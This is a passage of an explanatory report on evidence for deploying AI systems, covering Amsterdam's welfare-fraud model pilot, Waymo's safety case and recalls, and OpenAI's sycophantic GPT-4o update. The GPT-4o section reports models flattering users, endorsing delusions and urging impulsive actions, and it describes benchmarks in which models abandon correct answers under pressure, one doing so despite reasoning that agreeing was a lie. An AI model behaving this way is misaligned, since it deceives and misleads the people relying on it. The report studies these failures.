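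However, the city did not check whether the model treated parents differently. The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had made things worse for them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for those in particular neighbourhoods.

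### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. It began in April according to the city's pages, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports. According to the Algorithm Register, the model labelled each application, and an enforcement employee checked whether the flagged ones were worth investigating. If so, a second employee would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. A flag could therefore lead to a real investigation but could not by itself cause a rejection.

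The gaps between groups came back in the opposite direction:

| Who made the selection | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

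Nobody has established what caused the reversal. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain than the model's other main fault, flagging too many people. The training data contained such a high share of suspicious cases that a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

Chance may also have played a part, and the relative difference alone is not enough to judge that. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points either way, so there might be no real difference. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of about 4.1, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

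The accounts differ on whether the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the likelihood of finding such an application barely changed. The city says on its research site that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their code and the city's totals, while the research site gives no figures. But the journalists depended on the city's calculations, and city staff could not fully reproduce their earlier results when they repeated parts of the analysis.

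The pilot's design made this question hard to settle. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article says a person also reviewed each application, which may refer to the enforcement employee's check, but someone who has already seen the model's label is not selecting independently. In a fairer comparison, caseworkers would have screened the same 1,600 applications without seeing the labels. Investigators would also have checked a random sample of the applications that neither the caseworkers nor the model had flagged, to estimate how many problems both had missed.

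The city could also have first run the reweighted model silently on new applications, as hospitals did with the second sepsis model. Experts could have checked its flags, as they had for the original version, without affecting anyone.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Project manager Paul de Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

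Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month. The council discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and endorsed his decision in April.

Manage 1.1 of the AI RMF describes this kind of decision, and in Amsterdam the test results determined the outcome. It probably helped that the person who decided was not on the team that had spent years on the model. The city had also presented the project as an experiment and arranged an evaluation at the end, so stopping did not mean withdrawing a service that staff already depended on.

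The standard for continuing was less well designed. According to the city's research site, Groot Wassink stopped the project because it could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". No pilot could have met that condition, for the same reason that no test could prove IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias. Before the pilot, the city could instead have set the largest gap between groups it would accept and calculated how many applications it needed to detect a gap of that size.

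The decision also did not show that the caseworkers were fairer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city was going back to a process that had its own biases. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft City of Amsterdam letter from about mid-2024, Groot Wassink described plans for a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Comparing the two could show whether bias influenced whom staff chose to check. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

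The public record of the project is more favourable than the pilot's results. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists equal treatment and effectiveness among its advantages. It does not include the pilot's results.

### Whether the process worked or the purpose was wrong

Amsterdam arguably did what a responsible organisation should do. It measured its system, found that it did not do what the city had hoped, and stopped after a few months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam exposed few people to a faulty system by comparison, and it let outsiders examine what went wrong. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus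 €35,000 for Deloitte.

De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city should have stopped before the pilot. De Zwart said the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. This objection only partly applies to Smart Check, because the model assessed applications that people had already submitted. But its assessments were based partly on what investigators had found about other people with similar records.

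The council's argument about proportionality would apply even to a perfect model. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the city has to score 1,000 people to find 30. A defender could answer that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications and that a perfect model would spare the other 970 people an investigation. The disagreement is then about whether scoring people against a statistical profile intrudes on them more than having a caseworker read their forms. Bias tests can't settle that. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that the city had never debated such questions as a matter of policy. Officials had told city council members about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

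Other critics thought the money should have been spent differently. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city hire more people for personal contact with residents. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a wrong flag might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

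Some benefit recipients object to AI in these decisions whatever safeguards it has. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes a study of recipients' views in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI.

### Dutch rules and other public-sector audits

In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority set out five conditions under which public bodies may use risk profiling without a specific law. The bodies must address the risk of discrimination beforehand, check for discrimination periodically during use, and have a person meaningfully review a case before it has consequences. The profiling must not automatically have other significant effects, and people must be able to find out about it.

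The government accepted this advice, but Çapkurt (2025) doubts it in the Dutch law journal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*. The state's lawyers had concluded earlier in 2024 that using a profile to choose someone for an extra check probably falls under the EU's ban on decisions based solely on profiling. Çapkurt also argues that the authority overlooked further requirements in European human rights law. A public body's system could therefore pass its bias tests and still lack a legal basis.

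Çapkurt mentions another Dutch case, in which the student finance agency used risk profiling to choose which students to investigate, and this led to indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined a profiling system with an "unsupervised" bias detection tool, which searches the data for groups with unusual results without auditors having to name the groups in advance. Such tools could help with the problem de Zwart raised, although searching many small groups will also turn up some differences due to chance.

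Independent audits of AI systems in use are still uncommon, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes how few there are in public employment and welfare. It examines an employment system in use, drawing on five years of real decisions. Records that long let auditors see whether a gap persists or changes direction, which a pilot of a few months cannot show. Outsiders also need access to the findings. The audit of the Latin American child-welfare model was finished in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report.

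## Waymo's safety case and its road record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, whereas Amsterdam had about 1,600 applications on which to judge its welfare model. Waymo also maintains an assurance case for safety, or safety case, so outsiders can compare its argument with its large road record.

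According to its road record, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they have driven past stopped school buses, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways after several entered construction zones.

### An argument for the absence of unreasonable risk

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is that its driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), a paper by Waymo staff. The claim allows for some risk because every car poses some. ISO 26262, a car safety standard that Waymo draws on, defines an unreasonable risk as one unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate how often a car will crash, but they can't work out from the data alone how many crashes society should accept.

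Waymo divides the hazards into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, sensors and computers. A badly placed sensor might leave a blind spot, for example.
- Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, for instance if someone gets into a car to do harm.

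Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each layer and a measurable target for each criterion. Favarò and colleagues describe their paper as "a methods paper, not a results paper", so readers can learn how Waymo builds its argument but not whether the evidence is good enough.

The related standard for autonomous vehicle safety is UL 4600. Its primary author is Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, according to the *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) to Congress. Under UL 4600's definition, a safety case must show convincingly that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The environment matters for Waymo because most of its evidence comes from city streets, and it only recently began driving on freeways.

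### Twelve criteria and the decision to release

Waymo reviews its cars' readiness before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria for these reviews, which fall roughly into three groups:

- Engineering: system safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation.
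- Driving: collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress (such as stopping in the wrong place), compliance with the rules of the road, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and performance in situations that could cause severe injuries.
- Known and emerging problems: cautious estimates of how much harm each software bug could do, management of the remaining risks, and monitoring of cars in service.

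Some of these criteria concern behaviour and others concern process. In conflicts that other road users start, Waymo compares the car's collision avoidance with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. The assessment of system safety depends partly on whether staff have finished the planned analyses.

Waymo translates each rule of the road into testable requirements, and the car must then pass a minimum number of scenarios. For "prioritized compliance behaviors", Waymo also compares targets with the car's predicted performance, which it can express as a success rate per encounter. Evidence about school buses and closed lanes would belong in this part of the safety case.

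Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders uses these reports to draft a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release, how quickly to introduce it, where, and for how many miles. Capping the miles reduces the potential harm if the prediction is wrong.

Waymo does not use a formula to combine the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues describe a "qualitative aggregation" in which no criterion outranks the others, though they add that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result. But Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Everyone on the three levels works for Waymo, so outsiders have to trust both the targets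 and the people who apply them.

### What the 2025 audit covered

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that they applied these policies consistently. They confirmed that the programme followed a best practice from AVSC, an industry consortium, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information in confusing situations, and watched it in operation for several days.

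The audit is evidence about Waymo's process, much like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because Waymo did not announce that the auditors had tested the cars, rerun its simulations or agreed that the remaining risk was reasonable. The audit makes it more likely that Waymo's staff maintain the safety argument as they say they do, but the argument could still rely on a test that misses something, even if they maintain it well.

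The announcement also doesn't mention UL 4600, which has rules for independent assessors. According to Koopman's *Independence and Safety*, assessors must disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their technical competence. They must not have worked on the engineering, and their managers must be sufficiently independent of the design team. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence.

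### How Waymo compares its crashes with people's

Waymo treats its crash data as a check, after release, on the predictions in its safety case. Its own researchers carry out the analysis. The latest update on Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
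|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes over that distance. They were in about 182, or 841 fewer. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

The Waymo figures come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

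1. It takes police crash records and total miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100. Waymo's figures count each of its own cars in this way, so the human figures must too.
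3. It raises the number of injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city.

If Waymo skipped the third step and made no correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 per million miles, but the reduction would still be about 74%.

The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the human benchmark rates are 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Phoenix, and the gap comes mostly from the difference in human crash rates.

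The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, which makes it the right comparison for estimating how crashes would change if Waymo's cars replaced average drivers. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo notes that there isn't enough data on how far such people drive. Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

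### What other researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

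To get the second figure, the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars met that standard. The results also varied by city, with a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where there was little data.

Waymo quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", but IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count. Both analyses still depend on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplies. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president concluded that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

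Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, without using mileage. Its results agree with Waymo's studies that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen the most.

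A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which disputes the finding. The rate is apparently based on only three crashes, since one crash made up a third of the statistical case. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the rate for ride-hail drivers is exactly right, so Waymo's cars could be much safer than those drivers or much more dangerous.

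Waymo's own figure for serious crashes is also based on about three events, but at the human rate there would have been about 58. If the only uncertainty were chance variation in those three events, the reduction would probably be between 85% and 99%. The main uncertainty is whether the count is complete, because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

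In 2016 RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to provide clear evidence about their safety. Its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, points out that deaths are rare compared with the number of miles people drive. RAND used the same rule as in the example of the hospital summaries, where a sample of n cases with no failures rules out rates above about 3/n. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so:

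n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If driverless cars drove 275 million miles without a death, this would show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026 and has probably passed it since.

But the calculation requires that nobody has died. The website Failure First counts two deaths in crashes that Waymo reported from 2021 to 2025. Each death increases the distance that the cars must cover, even if another driver was to blame:

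| Deaths | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 6 | 1.1 billion |

By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver. RAND's death rate for human drivers implies about 1.9 deaths over that distance, so a count of two is almost no evidence either way. Even if Waymo's true death rate were half the human one, its cars would typically need to drive about 1.1 billion miles, with about six deaths, before the difference was clear. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) similarly argues that serious crashes are too rare for firm conclusions, though the reductions in injuries appear real.

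RAND's figure is also only a rough standard for a taxi fleet, because it includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts a fatal collision between two cars once, though the collision would appear in both drivers' records, so a fleet that drove exactly like average people would look more dangerous than they do. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare death rates and doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

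### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. Failure First reports more than 20 violations in Austin and at least six in Atlanta.

Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the problems in Atlanta began with the new school year in September 2025. Waymo said in its recall filing that a car could yield to a bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. The company said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025, and it issued the recall on 10 December. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update, so the cars need not go to a workshop. Koopman lists a further incident on 12 January 2026 and dismisses the claimed "material improvement" because violations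 were still occurring.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, and the agency noted that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. This shows that the update did not stop the violations, but not whether they became rarer, because the period after the update was much longer than the one before it and people were by then looking out for violations. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

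### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 because some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Within months, three cars again entered restricted construction zones, on separate occasions, near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

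On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways. The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED reported in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

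Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, although the order covered only California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The twelfth criterion in the safety case provides for such a suspension when monitoring reveals a serious risk, but Waymo announced this one only after a regulator had acted.

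On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles:

- Closed freeway lanes: a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Eleven such entries led to the recall, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, and in late November there was still no final fix.
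- Manual traffic control: a car may fail to stay stopped when a police officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo had reportedly already deployed an update.

Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company attributed the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances" and said it knew of no resulting collisions or injuries.

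The second recall concerns an ability that an outside organisation had tested. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for working with police and other emergency services. The review included closed-course tests, which confirmed that the car could "recognize instructions from officers" (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program*, 2024). The tests may well have been sound, but recognising an instruction to stop is different from obeying it until the officer gives another one, and Waymo has changed its software since. A closed course also can't reproduce every way an officer might direct traffic at a busy junction.

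### Why a low crash rate can hide these failures

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The claimed 82% reduction therefore applies to city streets and doesn't cover a closed freeway lane.

Encounters with school buses are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose a car meets a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles and passes it illegally 1% of the time. Over 271 million miles, that would make about 27,000 encounters and 270 violations. If one violation in 500 injured a child, that would add about half an injury crash to Waymo's 182, and the reduction would still be 82%. The cars could be many times more dangerous than human drivers around school buses without noticeably changing the overall figure.

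Crash data also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. None of the violations in the recall filings involved a reported collision, so they did not affect Waymo's crash rate. Favarò and colleagues warned in 2023 that aggregate measures may miss how a car performs "in single scenarios", which is why Waymo's safety case is supposed to assess individual events as well.

A success rate per encounter would be much more informative. To support a claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 randomly chosen encounters without a violation. On the invented figures above, the fleet would meet that many buses in 30 million miles. Waymo's criterion on road rules already provides for this kind of measure, but Waymo doesn't report in its published papers whether school buses were a priority, what the target was or whether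 the cars met it.

People disagree about how much such failures should count if the cars prevent hundreds of injuries overall. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing driverless cars early prevents more harm than waiting until they are nearly perfect. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a lower overall risk than human drivers isn't enough, partly because new technology can transfer risk from one group to another. For example, total injuries could fall because fewer adults were hurt at junctions, even if more children were hurt near buses. Koopman expects the public to judge driverless cars incident by incident, though he accepts that this isn't the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds.

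Regulators don't have to choose between the two positions if they can restrict a car only in the situations it handles badly. California closed its freeways to Waymo but let the service continue on city streets, where the evidence of its safety is much stronger.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objected that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. Most of the evidence comes from software that differs somewhat from what the cars run today. The benefits chatbot presents the same difficulty after a change of model.

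Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data in each group, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. It adds that researchers commonly combine several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating how much good the technology has done so far. The combined record is weaker evidence that the next release will be equally safe, and Waymo relies on its safety case for that.

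The objection matters more for rarer outcomes. Waymo's previous update, in *From the road* (2026), covered more than 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months, or nearly 4 million a week. Over that weekly distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars have about three. If a new software version were only as safe as the average human driver, Waymo could probably notice within a week or two of using it across the whole fleet. At the human rate, there would be less than one serious-injury crash a week, so detecting a change would take much longer. There would be a fatal crash only about every five or six months, and Waymo may replace the software several times before then. Evidence about the risk of death from a new version therefore has to come mainly from simulations and the rest of the safety case.

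## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI, like Waymo, often changes its software. In about a year it released five major updates to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 had passed the company's release checks, but it made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

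About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated GPT-4o praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. FXStreet (2025) gives the example of a user who proposed an online ice business that would sell plain water that customers would have to freeze. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges more serious effects, including "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions".

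By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the release checks found

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
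|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
| User trial (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
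| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model, judged by experienced staff | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not part of the release process. Tests for sycophancy already existed before 2025. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and to Sharma and colleagues, who studied five AI assistants.

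OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The good figures did not contradict their remarks, since a model can do well in mathematics and still have an odd manner. But the remarks probably looked weak beside figures from many conversations.

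The remarks were a good reason to run another test, though a company that blocked every release on a hunch would release very little. Suppose the old version flattered users in 20% of test conversations and the new one in 30%. With 400 conversations for each version, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about six points, so even a test this size would probably have detected the change.

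### How one preference raised two scores

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

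In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user describes a bad business plan and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The main signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of frank replies and 80% of flattering ones. If w is the weight of the users' ratings, the total rewards are:

frank reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

flattering reply = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w

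Flattery gets a higher reward than frankness once w exceeds 0.6. Suppose w starts at 0.4 and the developers test two changes, each of which raises it by 0.15. Either change alone brings w to 0.55, so training still favours frank replies, but both together bring it to 0.7, and training then favours flattery. Changes that look harmless separately can therefore lead to flattery when combined, and OpenAI suspects this is what happened.

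The developers then run a user trial, in which users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the old version's replies and 80% of the new version's. The trial is not an independent check of this apparent improvement, because the same liking for flattery produced both the training reward and the trial result. A trial with a million users would only measure that liking more precisely. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A better check would be to ask users a month later how the advice had turned out.

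It is plausible that the ratings signal contributed to the sycophancy, but outsiders can't tell how much. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed only that signal.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.

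*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5 describes a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

These measures are mostly process evidence, but outsiders have also measured the models' behaviour. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy in 20-turn conversations, with 3 as the highest rating. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. The GPT-4o in that study was presumably a later version than the one OpenAI withdrew, so the comparison probably doesn't include the model at its most sycophantic.

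### How sycophantic newer models are

Klem and Peters looked at less obvious forms of sycophancy. They gave four models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster at fault. Another model scored whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. The researchers also used 1,000 pairs of posts, each describing one dispute from opposite sides, and counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared both people.

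They ran the test on each company's consumer website and through its API, the interface that developers use to build products on a model. These are the shares of sycophantic results across all four measures:

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

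The researchers chose posts that called for criticism, so the percentages do not show that ChatGPT flatters people in four out of five conversations. Validating someone's feelings can also be ordinary kindness. The test with paired posts allowed only two answers, so a model could indicate that neither person was at fault only by clearing both.

The gap between the two columns is firmer evidence, because both used the same posts and scoring. It was not always in the same direction. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82% of disputes through the developer interface but only 43% on the website. The study could not identify the cause, though websites often add their own instructions and safety filters. A review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used developer interfaces, so most published evidence may not describe the products the public uses.

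Short tests can also miss sycophancy. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is wrong, never gives in and brings a new argument to every turn. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed a false fact and half assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it stated the user's mistaken belief as a general truth:

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
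|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the figures for false facts include between two and eight questions on which the model did not give the correct position at first. In most of the other cases, the model abandoned a correct answer. DeepSeek, for instance, correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, but on the twelfth turn it agreed that the lights weigh the cars, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

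Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the test measures how well models resist pressure rather than how often they mislead people. With 100 questions of each kind, the gap between 74% and 65% could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, but a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This is compatible with a 74% collapse rate, because a model can be much better than its predecessor and still give way to a stubborn user. Results also depend on the test used. According to Klem and Peters, one benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, while another ranked it the least.

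### Why release evidence expires

GPT-4o test results from March 2025 were for a different model from the one in use by 26 April. The name was the same, and OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new system prompt then changed the model's behaviour again, without any retraining. A test record therefore needs to include the system prompt and whether the testers used the website or the developer interface, as well as the version and date.

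A newer version of a model can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless. Good test results for an earlier version would not have revealed this.

Evidence can also become outdated when people start using the same model differently. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Test questions that represented typical use in early 2024 would have included too few of these conversations, where flattery can do more harm than in requests for code.

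### Obstacles to monitoring after release

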